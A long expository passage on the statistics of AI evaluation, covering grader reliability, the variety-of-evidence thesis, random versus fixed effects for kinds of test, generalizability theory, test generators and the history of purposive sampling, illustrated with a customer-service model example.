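In one of his invented examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the texts, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in memos drafted by a system that searches for cases. Neither study measured how often the search misses an essential case. If it does so on 20% of requests, and nothing in the memo reveals the omission, a fifth of the final memos will be defective even though both findings are true. Something similar seems to have happened with commercial products. Reynolds recounts that vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on authoritative databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested the tools of two vendors, each hallucinated on more than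 17% of queries.

Combining results from different studies can mislead, even when the studies cover the same systems and the same requests. Suppose a weak system produces 40 defective drafts in 100 and a strong one produces 10, and lawyers catch 45 of those 50, or 90%. Applying that rate to each system predicts that lawyers will miss 4 defective drafts from the weak system and 1 from the strong. But if most of the weak system's errors are invented citations, which are easy to spot, and most of the strong system's are omissions, the lawyers might catch 39 of the 40 and only 6 of the 10. They would then miss 1 defective draft from the weak system and 4 from the strong, the reverse of what the average catch rate predicts, even though that average is accurate.

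Reynolds distinguishes such chains from *convergence*, in which several kinds of evidence bear directly on one claim. The variety-of-evidence thesis is about convergence. He also describes *replacement*, in which a firm samples its own requests and measures the final result. The firm can then justify its decision without the benchmark, but its study does not show that the benchmark predicted anything.

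### When repeating a test works better

Repeating a test can mean checking the same prediction or using the same instrument. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, Hartmann and Bovens (2001) used a model to show that positive results from several independent instruments do not always confirm a hypothesis more than positive results from one. They thought the thesis plausibly covers instruments, which would imply that results from several should confirm it more.

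Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, assume that an instrument is either perfect or useless, and that the investigator doesn't know which. With probability r, it is perfect and always reports the truth. Otherwise, it gives a positive report with probability a, regardless of the facts. For the company, the instrument might be an automated grader that marks the model's replies as passes or failures.

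Suppose the company thinks a reply is as likely to have complied with its policy as not, and that r and a are both 0.2. It runs the grader on the reply twice and gets two passes. The probability of two passes is r + (1 − r)a², or 0.232, if the reply complied, and (1 − r)a², or 0.032, if it did not. The company's confidence that the reply complied therefore rises from 50% to 88%. If it had instead used two independent graders with the same r and a, the probabilities of two passes would have been 0.36² and 0.16², and its confidence would have risen only to 84%.

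Repetition does better here because a useless grader would seldom pass anything twice in a row. The second pass therefore suggests that the grader works, which makes the first pass more believable too. A pass from a different grader is less direct evidence that the first one works. Bovens and Hartmann prove that using two instruments is better than repeating one if and only if 1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0, where a is the probability that a useless grader passes a reply and r is the probability that the grader works. Repeating one grader can therefore win only when a and r are both below one half. In that case the grader is probably useless, and a company should perhaps get another one anyway.

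Their model also shows that varying the tests without varying the grader can slightly lower confidence in a hypothesis, a result that matters more for lenient graders. Suppose the company is testing its hypothesis that the model gives no authority to customers' messages, and checks two different predictions, each with probability 0.5 if the hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false. The grader is reliable with probability 0.3, and otherwise passes 95% of what it grades. A first pass raises the company's confidence in the hypothesis from 50% to 54.5%. If the same grader then passes the second prediction, confidence falls to 52.8%, because two surprising successes in a row make it more likely that the grader is passing nearly everything. With a separate, independent grader for the second prediction, confidence would have risen to 59%.

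Later philosophers have mostly argued about how an unreliable instrument behaves. Claveau's *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) replaced the biased coin with a broken instrument that always gives the same report. This better describes a program that returns the same verdict whenever it is given the same reply. If the chance that a grader is broken and always returns "pass" is again 0.2, one pass raises the company's confidence from 50% to 69%, and a second pass from that grader adds nothing. A second pass from a different grader raises it to 84%. In Claveau's model, two fully independent sources always confirm a claim more strongly than one source used twice.

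Claveau then allowed sources to be partly independent, and found that increasing their independence could reduce confirmation. Landes attributes this to the way Claveau measured independence. For some settings, the measure gives negative probabilities, such as −0.32% for the chance that one source is reliable while the other is stuck on "fail". Landes replaces it with a measure under which probabilities change linearly between full dependence and full independence. If each of two graders has a 20% chance of being reliable, the chance that both are reliable is 20% under full dependence, 4% under full independence, and 12% halfway between. With this measure, more independence always helps in Claveau's model, and in the other models it hurts only where two independent sources were already worse than one.

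In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, Osimani and Landes (2021) assume less extreme versions of both kinds of instrument. Reliable sources sometimes err, and biased sources favour the hypothesis without always reporting in its favour. A medical study paid for by a drug's manufacturer might be biased in this way, as they explain in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*. Repeating a test can still support the hypothesis better than varying it, but only if a positive report from the biased source is better evidence than one from the reliable source. Suppose a reliable study detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time, a ratio of 16 to 1. A biased study that always detects a real effect would have to report false ones less than 6.25% of the time to exceed that ratio, which would make it hardly biased.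 Osimani and Landes find that the variety of evidence thesis holds in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased.

The thesis is a good rule, but it has exceptions because agreement between results is evidence about the instrument as well as the hypothesis. The company can often get evidence about the instrument more directly. Bovens and Hartmann discuss archaeologists who check a dating method on objects with dates carved into them. Staff could likewise give the grader replies they know are wrong and see whether it passes them.

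### Tests that go wrong together

All of these comparisons depend on what independence means. Two good tests will usually agree because both respond to the same facts about the system, and this does not make them dependent in the relevant sense. Bovens and Hartmann call two instruments independent if, once we know whether the prediction is true, learning one instrument's result would not change what we expect from the other. Any agreement that the prediction's truth or falsity does not explain must have another source, and two kinds of test can share several such sources.

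One weakness that different kinds of test can share is the grader. In the refund example, five passes on A and five on B gave a likelihood ratio of 25 against the day-counting shortcut, assuming every pass was correct. If there is a 10% chance that the grader used for both kinds passes everything, the ratio falls to about 5. It can never exceed 10, however many kinds of test the company adds, because a model with the shortcut would always have at least a 10% chance of a perfect record. A second independent grader would therefore help more than another dozen kinds of test. If two such graders, each with this 10% risk, mark all ten replies and pass every one, the ratio is about 18 and the ceiling rises to 100.

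Shared source material can cause the same problem. If the manual misprints the refund period as 60 days, and staff use it to write both the product questions and the refund tests, the model will score well on both for giving customers the wrong answer. Reynolds writes more generally that three tests built from the same materials do not provide three independent routes to a conclusion. He adds that results from related models also depend on each other. A grader built from the same model as the customer-service chat may miscount days in the same way, and so mark the chat's wrong answers as correct.

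Two kinds of test may also reveal less when the same person writes both. Someone who has never thought about customers with two purchases will leave them out of both the complaints and the refund requests. Every kind may even be recognisable as a test.

Landes notes that independence is a matter of degree, giving the examples of witnesses who stood next to each other and algorithms that use similar random number generators. Independence also depends on the type of error. Two graders from different companies may have independent programming faults but still both rely on the misprinted manual. Catching the manual's mistake requires someone to check the refund period against the terms of sale.

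## What is estimated when kinds of test are chosen at random?

Suppose a supplier sells the company a catalogue of several thousand kinds of customer-service test, each with many items. The company is considering a cheaper model but can't run every item, so it picks ten kinds at random and then 100 random items from each. The cheaper model succeeds on 80% of the 1,000 items, and its success rate varies from kind to kind with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

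The catalogue is a sampling frame for kinds as well as for items, so the company has a random sample at both stages. It can estimate the model's average success rate over the whole catalogue, counting each kind equally, and the estimate's margin of error, which is much wider than one would expect from 1,000 items.

### Two sources of luck

Write μ for the average success rate over the catalogue. The score on item j of kind i, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, is then

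yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is how much better or worse the model does on kind i than on average, and eᵢⱼ is whatever else makes it pass or fail that item. The variance of aᵢ across the catalogue is the between-kind variance, τ². The average variance of eᵢⱼ is the within-kind variance, σ². If the company draws k kinds and n items from each, its mean score contains k independent values of aᵢ and kn independent values of eᵢⱼ. The variance of an average of independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by the number of draws, so

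variance of the mean = τ²/k + σ²/(kn)

The first term comes from the random choice of kinds, and the second from the random choice of items within each kind. Adding items per kind reduces only the second term, while adding kinds reduces both.

In the example, τ² is 0.15², or 0.0225. The total variance of a success-or-failure score with a mean of 80% is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, which leaves 0.1375 for σ². The variance of the mean is therefore 0.0225/10 + 0.1375/1,000, or about 0.0024, and its square root, the standard error, is 4.9 points. Because the company estimates the between-kind variance from only ten kinds, it has to multiply the standard error by 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives a 95% margin of about 11 points either way.

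An analyst who ignored the kinds and treated all 1,000 items as independent would report a margin of 2.5 points. That margin would be correct if every item came from a different randomly chosen kind. Because items share kinds, the 1,000 items estimate the average no more precisely than 67 independent items would.

| Design | Total items | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of 100 items | 1,000 | 11.1 |
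| 10 kinds of 1,000 items | 10,000 | 10.8 |
| 40 kinds of 25 items | 1,000 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 kinds of 1 item | 1,000 | 2.5 |

Using ten times as many items per kind barely reduces the margin, whereas spreading the same number of items over 40 kinds halves it. But adding a kind usually costs more than adding an item, because somebody has to set up the kind. If setting up a kind costs C times as much as running one item, the best number of items per kind is √(C × σ²/τ²). For C = 100 that is about 25. The company could then run 16 kinds of 25 items for the price of ten kinds of 100, with a margin of about 9 points.

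The company may care less about the average than about one new kind, such as requests about a product it hasn't launched yet. Even if it knew μ exactly, the new kind's success rate would vary around μ with a standard deviation of 15 points. Adding the uncertainty about μ gives a margin of about 36 points, so the range is 44% to 116%.

No success rate can exceed 100%, so the calculation wrongly treats rates as if they could vary equally far in both directions. Statisticians usually avoid this by working with the *logit* of the success rate p, log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. A success rate of 80% has a logit of 1.39. If kinds of test vary around that value with a standard deviation of 1, the logits two standard deviations below and above it correspond to success rates of 35% and 97%. The average success rate would then be about 76% rather than 80%, because rates fall further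 below 80% than they rise above it. An analyst reporting a result from the logit scale therefore has to say whether it describes a typical kind or the average over kinds.

Differences between kinds can be this large in practice. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, gave four language models the same reading-comprehension test in several languages and scored the answers out of 100. The standard deviation between languages ranged from 5 to 12 points, depending on the model. Within a language, generating new answers and resampling the questions together changed the score by only about 1 point. Error bars that covered only the variation within a language would have been a poor guide to how the models do in another language.

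### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

The company could also use its 1,000 scores to estimate only how well the model does on the ten kinds it tested. The first term of the formula then disappears, because choosing the kinds at random adds no error to an estimate about those ten alone, and the margin falls to 2.3 points. Statisticians call this treating kinds as a *fixed effect*. If the ten are instead treated as a sample from a larger population of kinds, they are a *random effect*, and the margin is 11 points.

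For a finite catalogue of K kinds, the first term becomes (1 − k/K) × τ²/k. With 40 kinds in the catalogue, the margin would be a little under 10 points. With ten, the company would have tested every kind, and the random-effect calculation would match the fixed-effect one. So an analyst has to decide which population of kinds she means before she can calculate a margin, and she can't infer it from the scores.

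In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark complained that researchers tested people on a small set of words and then drew conclusions about the whole language. He called this mistake the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his thought experiment. One experimenter believes that people do some task better with nouns than with verbs, another believes the reverse, and in fact there is no difference. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests them on many people. The first may happen to pick easy nouns and the second easy verbs, and both can then report a statistically significant result. Testing more people won't help, because it only measures the same words more precisely.

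In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments in which there was no real difference. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for chance variation among people or among words, but not both, gave false alarms at least ten times as often as they should. A test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time would then give them at least half the time.

### New items or new kinds?

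Keller and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI benchmarks in their February 2026 report for NIST, AI 800-3. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to them. They calculated both for 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (examination questions in several languages).

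Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy have different margins of error. If a model always gave the same answer to the same question, one run would establish its benchmark accuracy exactly, but its generalized accuracy would still be uncertain because other questions might be harder. According to NIST, the usual method of dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √n gives margins that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

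Keller and colleagues also fitted *generalized linear mixed models*, which combine fixed and random effects on a scale such as the logit. These models gave narrower margins for generalized accuracy, but they rely on extra assumptions that an evaluator can only partly check.

"Similar" has to mean similar in kind here. Generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond describes further science questions of the same type, not legal questions or conversations with angry customers. In the two-stage formula, it accounts for variation due to which items are chosen, but not which kinds of test.

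Even this narrower population is hard to define. NIST reports that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly difficult for the 22 models, so generalized accuracy depends on how many of the "similar" questions are about chemistry. The question writers' difficulty labels are not enough to define "similar" either, because they were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

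### Generalizability theory

Psychologists and educational researchers have a general method for deciding which sources of luck to count, called *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. As *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains, the theory divides error among sources such as raters, test items and testing occasions, whereas older test theory lumped all error together. Each source is a *facet*, and the investigator specifies a *universe* of conditions over which she wants her conclusion to hold. She can then estimate how reliable a different design would be before running it.

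Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Their main data come from a public leaderboard with nine benchmarks, 54 models and almost 30,000 attempts at tasks. They ask how reliably the scores rank the models. Leaving aside the software that connects each model to its tools, their formula for k benchmarks with n tasks each is

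reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MB/k + σ²_E/(kn))

Here σ²_M is the variance of the models' underlying differences, σ²_MB is how much their relative advantages change from one benchmark to another, and σ²_E is the remaining variation from task to task. The last two terms have the same form as the two-stage formula. Benchmark difficulty doesn't appear because a benchmark that is equally hard for every model doesn't change the ranking.

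For this reason, a comparison of two models can be much more precise than either model's score. Suppose the company runs its old and new models on the same ten kinds of test. Each model's success rate might vary across kinds by 15 points, while the gap between the models varies by 5. With plenty of items in each kind, the company would know either model's average to within about 11 points and the average gap to within about 4.

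Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 if all the tasks come from one benchmark, and 0.75 if the same number of tasks is spread over all nine. If differences between benchmarks were the only source of error, using nine would give about 0.88. Part of the shortfall comes from the connecting software, or *scaffold*, because some models do relatively better with one scaffold than with another. On one web-browsing benchmark, adding infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, so the evaluator would need to add scaffolds instead.

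Estimates like these are uncertain when there are few kinds of test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed five models on four safety benchmarks with four scaffolds, and found a reliability of 0.25 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. About 59% of the variance came from changes in the models' relative standing between benchmarks. The projected reliability for twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds was 0.51. Even this wide interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks, because it was calculated by resampling the models while keeping the same four benchmarks.

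The company has the same problem with its ten kinds. If it estimates a between-kind standard deviation of 15 points, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 28. The multiplier of 2.26 allows for this uncertainty if success rates across kinds roughly follow a bell curve. It would not be adequate if the model did well on nearly all kinds and disastrously on one in fifty. Ten random kinds would include none of the disastrous ones about 82% of the time, and the company would then overestimate the average success rate and underestimate the spread.

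### Borrowing information between kinds

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a method and software from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The method groups items into subdomains and subdomains into domains, and gives each level its own variance. Because the method is Bayesian, the analyst also states in advance how large she expects those variances to be.

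Its main attraction is *partial pooling*, in which results on each kind influence the estimates for the others. Suppose the model succeeds on five of the ten items in one of the company's kinds of test, while the other kinds average 80%. Taken alone, this result suggests a success rate of 50%, but ten items are weak evidence. In the simplest version, the kind's own result gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + σ²/n), which is 0.62 here, and the overall average gets the rest, so the estimate becomes 61%. With 50 successes on 100 items, it would be 52%.

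Pooling like this reduces error on average if the analyst has no prior reason to think one kind of test differs from the others. It is less suitable for finding failures. If the ten items were attempts to get an unauthorised discount, the company would have good reason to expect failures, and moving the estimate towards the model's record on warranties could hide them.

A worked example in *HiBayES* shows how much depends on the number of kinds of test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. Its estimated success rate was 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). With so many items, the ordinary standard-error formula gives almost the same intervals.

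The estimate of overall performance depends on how the two domains are weighted. Averaging all the items would give about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model gives roughly two thirds, midway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues regard this as the intuitive answer, and it does stop the larger benchmark from dominating. But equal weighting is also a choice, and a company whose staff mostly want help with code would need a figure nearer 47%.

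Two domains also provide very little information about a population of domains. If someone had drawn coding and reasoning at random from a long list, the standard error of their average would be 18.5 points. With only two draws, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7, so the margin would be 235 points and the interval would include every possible success rate. A Bayesian analysis can give a narrower interval because of the analyst's prior assumptions. In this example, those assumptions make it 95% likely that the standard deviation between domains is below 0.2 on the logit scale, which is about 4 points for a success rate near 65%. The two domains were 1.8 apart on that scale. Luettgau and colleagues say that hierarchical estimates support more confident generalization to new contexts, including real-world deployment, but with two hand-picked domains that confidence has to come mostly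 from the priors.

### Where would the kinds come from?

Researchers didn't draw those two domains at random from a list, nor did they draw most of the other kinds in these studies that way. Hardy and colleagues treat their nine benchmarks as draws from the "battery of contemporary agent evaluations", but note that doing well on similar tasks doesn't establish that a benchmark represents all real-world uses. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three ways of prompting a model as a sample from a broader universe of common strategies. In both cases, researchers chose or inherited the kinds and then analysed them as if they had been chosen at random.

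The company's catalogue has this problem indirectly, because the computer drew at random from kinds of test that the supplier's staff had invented. The margin of 11 points therefore covers the difference between the ten kinds drawn and the whole catalogue, but not the difference between the catalogue and what customers will ask.

Statisticians have long known that random sampling leaves this second step open. Cornfield and Tukey (1956), in *Average Values of Mean Squares in Factorials*, observed that inference usually has two parts, and only the first is statistical. A geneticist who experiments on one race of fruit fly can use statistics to draw conclusions about that race. She will often extend them to the whole species, which may be wise, but that relies on her knowledge of biology. They compared this to crossing a river by way of an island. Statistics is the bridge to the island, and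 knowledge of the subject is the bridge from there to the far bank.

If the company treats the kinds of test as random instead of fixed, its statistical conclusion covers the whole catalogue instead of ten kinds. That is closer to a conclusion about the customers, but the margin of error grows from 2.3 points to 11. Cornfield and Tukey thought such a trade often worthwhile, especially when the rest of the inference, which relies on subject knowledge instead of statistics, is weak. It usually is weak for language models, because nobody understands them as well as chemists understand pure compounds.

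The psychologist Jane Loevinger doubted that there was a population of tests to sample from. Many test theorists of her time accepted *domain sampling*, the view that the items in a psychological test are a sample from a larger domain of possible items. McDonald's *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice* lists "universe of content" and "universe of admissible measurements" as near synonyms for this domain. Loevinger objected that a population must have members that one could in principle catalogue, even if the catalogue would never end. Nobody can catalogue all possible tests, since test writers think them up and no rule generates them.

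The between-kind variance still has some use despite her objection. If the company's staff had made up ten kinds and found a standard deviation of 15 points, they would know that the average depends heavily on which kinds they include. But they couldn't treat the 11-point margin as a safe upper limit. They may have exaggerated the spread by trying to make their kinds as different as possible, or understated it by all working from the same manual.

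One way to meet the objection is to sample the people who think up the tests. If the company has 200 support staff, it can draw ten names at random and ask each person to devise one kind of test. The staff list is a proper sampling frame, so the two-stage formula applies to the kinds of test that the staff would devise if asked. These kinds form a real population, probably a more useful one than the supplier's catalogue, though it still excludes anything that none of the 200 would think of.

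### Test generators

A *test generator* addresses Loevinger's objection more directly, because it supplies the rule she said was missing. It produces test items at random from a distribution its designer has specified. The company could write a program that picks a subject, a language, a number of purchases and a degree of annoyance, each with a stated probability, then writes a matching message. Each combination of settings is a kind, and the program can draw as many kinds as the company wants. The generator is a sampling frame for its own output, so every margin calculated from it is correct for that output.

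Ball and colleagues used very simple generators to test GPT-4, a model now well out of date. One made a list of 20 words by randomly choosing "mango" or "peach" for each word, and the model had to count the mangoes. There are 2²⁰ such lists, just over a million, and all are equally likely. The model was right on 48.2% of 500 lists. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 4.4 points, which is valid for that question over those million lists.

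The researchers then made changes that would hardly matter to a person. When they replaced the fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra", the success rate fell to 29.6%. When each word had a 70% chance of being "mango" instead of 50%, it was 30.8%. When they kept the original lists but put them before the question instead of after it, with slightly different wording, it rose to 76.2%. Ball and colleagues conclude that the usual margin is only a lower bound on the uncertainty about whether the model can count. If one treats the four versions as random draws from a population of counting tests, the margin around their average is about 35 points. But the researchers picked the versions themselves, so that figure doesn't rest on a clearly defined population either.

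A designer can respond by building the changes into the generator, so that it also draws the words, proportions and phrasing at random. (Some psychologists do something similar in *metastudies*, which vary many features of an experiment at random within stated ranges.) This brings the population sampled closer to the one of interest, but the problem remains because someone still has to choose the vocabulary, the range of proportions and the set of phrasings. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a mathematics test built from templates, treats both the templates and the languages as random effects in its statistical analysis. Software can produce unlimited instances of a template, but that doesn't make the templates or the languages a random sample.

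The error in the company's estimate of its customers' experience therefore has two parts:

estimate − true rate for customers = (estimate − generator's average) + (generator's average − true rate for customers)

Drawing more items at random from the generator can make the first part as small as the company likes, but it doesn't change the second. Suppose the company runs enough items to know that the model's average success rate on the generator's items is 80%. Suppose also that 10% of real requests are of kinds the generator never produces, such as those involving two purchases, and that the generator represents the other 90% perfectly. The true success rate could be as low as 72%, if the model fails on all the requests the generator leaves out, or as high as 82%, if it succeeds on all of them. If the generator leaves out 30% of real requests, the range is 56% to 86%.

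These limits may be good enough for some decisions, and they require no assumption about how the model behaves on the missing requests. But the company needs to know how large the missing share is, and that the generator produces everything else in the right proportions. To learn either, the company would have to look at what customers send, because drawing more items from the generator can't show it.

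## How have surveys and social science managed without a random sample?

Statisticians once regarded *purposive sampling*, which means choosing cases by judgement, as a respectable alternative to random sampling. The cases might be chosen to match the population on known features, for example, or to be as varied as possible. In 1926 a commission of the International Statistical Institute said both methods had advantages and defects, and saw special reason to use purposive sampling where random selection was difficult. Official statisticians had largely abandoned purposive sampling by the 1940s, partly because of an argument about one Italian sample.

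### The Italian census sheets

In November 1926, the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had to decide which household sheets from the 1921 census to save before the originals were destroyed. They wanted to keep about 15% as a sample for research that nobody had planned yet, and they decided to keep whole districts, 29 out of 214. They calculated that 29 districts drawn at random had only about an 8% chance of coming very close to the national mean income, so they chose the districts by judgement. They looked for a set whose averages matched Italy's on seven characteristics, called *controls*, including the birth rate.

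The averages of the seven controls agreed well with the national figures. Because the census results were already published, Gini and Galvani could also check characteristics they had not balanced, and their averages often agreed poorly. The distributions agreed even less well, including those of the controls. They were dissatisfied and wondered whether anyone could give a precise meaning to "a generally representative sample".

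Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, explained what had gone wrong. Matching the average of a control ensures the right average for another characteristic only if the two are linearly related. When he plotted the mean income of the Italian districts against their birth rates, the relationship was far from linear.

Neyman also made up a small population to show the effect. It has three groups of equal size, with low, middling and high values of a control. One balanced sample takes one person from each end group and five from the middle, so its average for the control is right. If the characteristic being estimated has a straight-line relationship with the control, the sample's estimate of it is right too. Neyman then made the relationship curved by raising the middle group's values of that characteristic until the population average was 3. The balanced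 sample now gave 5.14, because it drew five of its seven people from a group containing a third of the population. An estimate that gave each group its true weight was off by only 0.08, however much he raised the middle group's values.

The company could make the same mistake with message length. Suppose half of its customers' messages have 50 words and half have 150, and the staff write test messages of 100 words to match the average. If the model fails on 10% of the long messages and on none of the others, its true failure rate is 5%, but the staff will measure zero. They could fix this by matching the whole distribution of lengths, but the test messages could still differ from real ones in features unrelated to length, such as whether the customer has bought two things.

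Neyman proposed calling a sampling method representative only if it lets the statistician say how accurate the results are, whatever the unknown properties of the population. A method that meets this definition can still give a wrong answer. A purposive sample can give a perfect answer, and Neyman attributed such successes to "the uncontrollable intuition of the investigator and good luck".

His second complaint was that the sample had too few units. He compared picking a few large districts to staking £100 on a single bet instead of making a hundred bets of £1. Gini and Galvani could have sampled from 8,354 communes, but they used districts because balancing seven averages across so many communes was too difficult. Brewer estimates in *The Second Controversy* that a 15% sample of communes would have contained 1,200 or 1,300 units, so Gini and Galvani gave up most of their possible sample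 size to balance the sample.

Neyman combined variety with random selection. For a survey of Polish workers, he recommended *stratified random sampling*, in which the statistician divides the population into groups and draws at random within each. The Polish institute that ran the survey divided the country's 123,383 small districts into 113 groups and drew 1,621 districts from them. A company with a log of real messages could do the same by sorting them by subject and drawing at random from each subject.

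Neyman was less happy with a survey of Bulgarian farms, whose investigators drew villages from 28 groups but favored those with farms resembling the farms of the whole group. He pointed out that if they succeeded in choosing such villages, the sample would misrepresent how much villages differ. An evaluator who selects "typical" kinds of test will tend to underestimate the variance between kinds for the same reason.

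### What happened to purposive samples afterwards

Arthur Bowley, who had worked out the theory of purposive selection, asked in his vote of thanks for Neyman's lecture whether confidence intervals were a "confidence trick". Random sampling spread despite his objection. Brewer regards the 1940 US census as a crucial event because officials put additional questions to a one-in-twenty sample.

A hand-picked sample can still support an estimate if the statistician has a good *model* of the population, meaning assumptions about how the unmeasured characteristics depend on the measured ones. For about two decades, most survey statisticians rejected such models. Brewer recalls visiting the US Census Bureau in the 1960s in the hope of persuading Morris Hansen, who had helped to design the 1940 sample, that models had some uses. Hansen said "We don't need models" and changed the subject. William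 Cochran, at Harvard, agreed with Brewer that models had a useful but limited role.

Balancing also came back, combined with random selection. *Sample survey theory and methods* describes a method published by Deville and Tillé in 2004, which gives every unit a known chance of selection while matching the sample to known totals. Statisticians in Europe, especially France, use it for surveys of businesses. They get the matching that Gini and Galvani wanted, and random selection still protects them against bias from whatever they have not matched. But the method needs a list to draw from, and no list of next year's customers exists yet.

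### Varied samples and causal claims

Neyman allowed one exception to his advice. An investigator who wants to know how one quantity changes with another can do better by picking cases far apart. Suppose the company wants to know whether the model fails more often as messages get longer, and suppose the failure rate rises in a straight line. If the staff put half of the test messages at 50 words and half at 150, the standard error of the slope will be about 42% smaller than if they spread the same number evenly between those lengths. The sample would represent the customers poorly, but the company isn't using it to describe them. With only two lengths, the staff also couldn't check whether the failure rate rises in a straight line.

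In their 1979 book *Quasi-Experimentation*, the psychologists Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell recommended a similar approach to studying causes, which they called *deliberate sampling for heterogeneity*. A researcher who cannot draw people, places and times at random chooses them to be as different as possible. If a reading programme helps children in villages and in cities, with new teachers and experienced ones, and on several different reading tests, its effect probably does not depend on those differences. Interview researchers reason in the same way. Sustainability Methods' *Sampling for Interviews* quotes Robinson's argument that something shared by a diverse group of cases is more likely to hold widely than something shared by a uniform group.

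Causal claims need this kind of check because a cause usually produces its effect only under certain conditions. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) gives the example of Endostatin, a drug that shrank tumours in one Boston laboratory in the 1990s. Other respected researchers could not repeat the result, even with drugs shipped from that laboratory. They succeeded only after travelling there to learn how to make, transport, store and inject the drug. The original team had not known which details mattered because they had never varied them.

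The reasoning works best for the *direction* of an effect. Suppose the company adds a line to the model's instructions telling it to check the order record before answering. Staff write ten very different kinds of test and give each message to the model with and without the line. They use enough messages to measure the change on each kind accurately. The failure rate falls by 8 percentage points on five kinds and by 1 point on the other five. For customers whose requests all belong to these kinds, the overall change is

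overall change = Σ wᵢdᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of requests of kind i and dᵢ is the change on that kind. If the first five kinds make up 10% of requests, the failure rate falls by 1.7 points, and if they make up 90%, it falls by 7.3. The company therefore doesn't know how much the line will help. It does know that the line will help, because the shares cannot be negative and every dᵢ has the same sign.

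This argument covers only mixtures of the ten kinds. To extend it to an eleventh, the company has to assume that whatever sets the new kind apart matters no more than the differences already tested. That assumption is easier to accept if the ten are as unlike each other as possible, but the company still can't calculate how likely it is to be true. The company must also look at each kind separately. If the line helped on five and hurt on five, the average effect might be close to zero, and staff could wrongly conclude that the line had no effect.

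A population average is much harder to estimate from a varied sample, because it depends on how common each kind of case is. Deliberate variety makes the estimate worse by giving rare cases as much space as common ones. *Heterogeneity Sampling*, a teaching slide on research methods, recommends this kind of sampling for collecting every opinion when the researcher does not care how many people hold each one. That suits an evaluator who is looking for failures, but it is no use for setting staffing levels.

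Suppose a researcher studying pay chooses employers that are as different as possible. If trained workers earn more at every one of them, she has good evidence that the link between training and pay is general. But if she chose as many tiny employers as large ones for the sake of variety, her figure for average pay could be badly wrong.

### Five principles for generalising

In their 2002 book, Shadish and colleagues set out five principles that scientists follow when they generalise about causes without a random sample. The examples here apply those principles to the extra line in the model's instructions.

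1. *Surface similarity*: the researcher judges whether the cases studied resemble the cases she wants to know about. The test messages should look like what customers write.
2. *Ruling out irrelevancies*: she shows that certain differences leave the result unchanged. The line might help as much in Welsh as in English.
3. *Making discriminations*: she looks for differences that do change the result. The line might help with refunds and make the model worse at handling complaints.
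4. *Interpolation and extrapolation*: she estimates values between those tested, and more cautiously beyond them. Tests at 50 and 150 words may say something about 100 words, and less about 1,000.
5. *Causal explanation*: she works out why the effect occurs, and uses the explanation to predict where else it will.

Varied samples help mainly with the second and third principles. They give only weak support for the fifth, because ten successes on ten kinds of test may all have different causes, or one cause that nobody has identified. The principles are also advice about judgement, so two researchers can follow all five and still disagree about whether a result will hold in a new setting, and they have no confidence interval to settle the disagreement.

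### Sampling situations as well as people

Psychologists usually take more care over choosing people than over choosing what to show them. In the 1940s, Egon Brunswik argued that researchers who want to know how people cope with their surroundings should do the opposite. He called for *representative design*, in which the researcher samples situations from the environment where people live. In one of his studies, an experimenter interrupted a student at irregular intervals during her day and asked her to judge the size of whatever she was looking at. Her judgements closely followed the objects' true sizes.

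Brunswik avoided having to list all possible situations by sampling moments. The company could do the same with a live system by checking what the model is doing at randomly chosen times. It would have to give more weight to moments when many customers are writing, and the result would apply only to the period sampled.

Few psychologists followed him. During an earlier crisis in social psychology, critics complained that findings did not hold outside the laboratory. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* quotes one of them, Epstein, who doubted that even a repeatable result would hold if the stimuli changed slightly.

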